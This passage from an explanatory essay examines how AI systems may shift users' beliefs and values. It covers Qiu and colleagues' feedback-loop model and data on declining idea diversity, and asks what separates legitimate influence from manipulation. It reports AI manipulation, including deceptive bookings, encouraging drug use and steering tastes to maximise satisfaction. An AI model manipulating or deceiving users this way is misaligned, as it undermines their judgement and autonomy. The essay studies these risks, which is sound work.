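The same difficulty appears in the rated conversations, where users who had adopted distorted beliefs gave Claude better ratings than average. Users who showed signs of having acted or judged against their values gave ratings far below average, probably because those signs often included regret. People seem to object to influence they notice, which is some protection against clumsy manipulation but not against manipulation that leaves them satisfied.

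### When models and users learn from each other

People also influence AI systems, which learn from what people write and which answers they prefer. Qiu and colleagues argue that this feedback loop could lock in false beliefs.

In their model, one AI adviser and a number of users try to estimate some quantity, and each user keeps making measurements of their own. The adviser gives weight λ₁ to each user's belief, and each user gives weight λ₂ to the adviser's. A weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. Users treat the adviser as an independent source, although part of what it tells them is what they told it earlier. They therefore count their own evidence twice, and the adviser then learns from their inflated confidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will settle on a false answer if

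(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of users. With 100 users, this happens whenever both weights are above 0.1. The condition is harder to meet in practice than it looks, because people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group, and they can also check facts elsewhere. But nobody in the model is trying to influence anyone. Beliefs could become fixed this way even if every developer had removed the incentive to manipulate.

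To see how this might happen with opinions, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of a small language model play people with different views, taken from an online debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "expert" that only summarised their own views. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group ended up near one extreme. Language models may be much more willing than people to agree with an expert, so the experiment illustrates the idea but doesn't show that people would behave the same way.

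They then studied 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over about a year, and measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, as one would expect if every new version had learned from users and repeated their views back to them. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

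Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Their data also cover only what people type to a chatbot, and a user might stop asking it about religion but keep their faith. They suggest that AI companies run randomised trials with their own chatbots, which could separate the effect of a new model from other changes happening at the same time. To find out whether values change, researchers would also have to ask participants what they care about, repeatedly and over several years.

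### What separates influence from manipulation?

Parents, teachers, friends and novelists have always shaped our values, and most of us are glad that some of them did. Someone might therefore ask why it would be any worse for an AI system to do the same.

We cannot answer this question from the mathematics alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's example can seem harmful or beneficial depending on the story, even if the numbers stay the same. Suppose the system gives Bob music lessons, which he hates at first and later loves. The lessons also score −100 and then +100, but few people would call them manipulation.

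One possible test is whether the person agreed to the change beforehand. This is too strict, because small children can't agree to most of their education, and someone raised to despise foreigners might never agree to become more tolerant. Testing whether the person approves afterwards is too lenient, because Bob the conspiracy theorist approves of how he was changed.

A better test is whether the method of influence respects a person's judgement. A teacher does this by giving reasons that a pupil can examine and reject, while a liar or a flatterer does not. The false booking in Williams and colleagues' experiment fails this test, and so does the encouragement of people who were tempted by drugs. The test is harder to apply to a system that offers 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, because it seems to be giving reasons but hardly anyone could check them all.

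The influencer's reason for choosing a change also matters. Music lessons may make a pupil harder to please, so that she no longer enjoys some of the songs she used to love. A good teacher accepts that, but a system that maximises her satisfaction would avoid it unless her new tastes left her more satisfied in the end. The system would therefore tend to steer her towards whichever tastes were easiest to satisfy. The same objection often applies to advertisers and cult leaders, so it isn't specific to machines.

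Human influence is also unreliable, and it comes from many sources. Parents who want obedient children often fail, partly because their children meet other adults and read other books. Bob's friends might talk him out of his conspiracy theories. A superintelligence that advised nearly everyone, and could predict how each person would respond, might make such failures much rarer. Hackenburg and colleagues' results don't suggest that present systems have that kind of control, since most of the effect they measured had disappeared within a year.

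To say that people would lose something under such a system, we need a view about which changes in values are legitimate. Judging the result only by people's original values would count the end of many old prejudices as a loss, but if we used only their final values, we couldn't object to a system that kept people in cages and made them happy to stay there. Most people could see what was wrong with the cages without an exact theory, but many real changes would be harder to judge, especially if they took a generation and most people welcomed each step.
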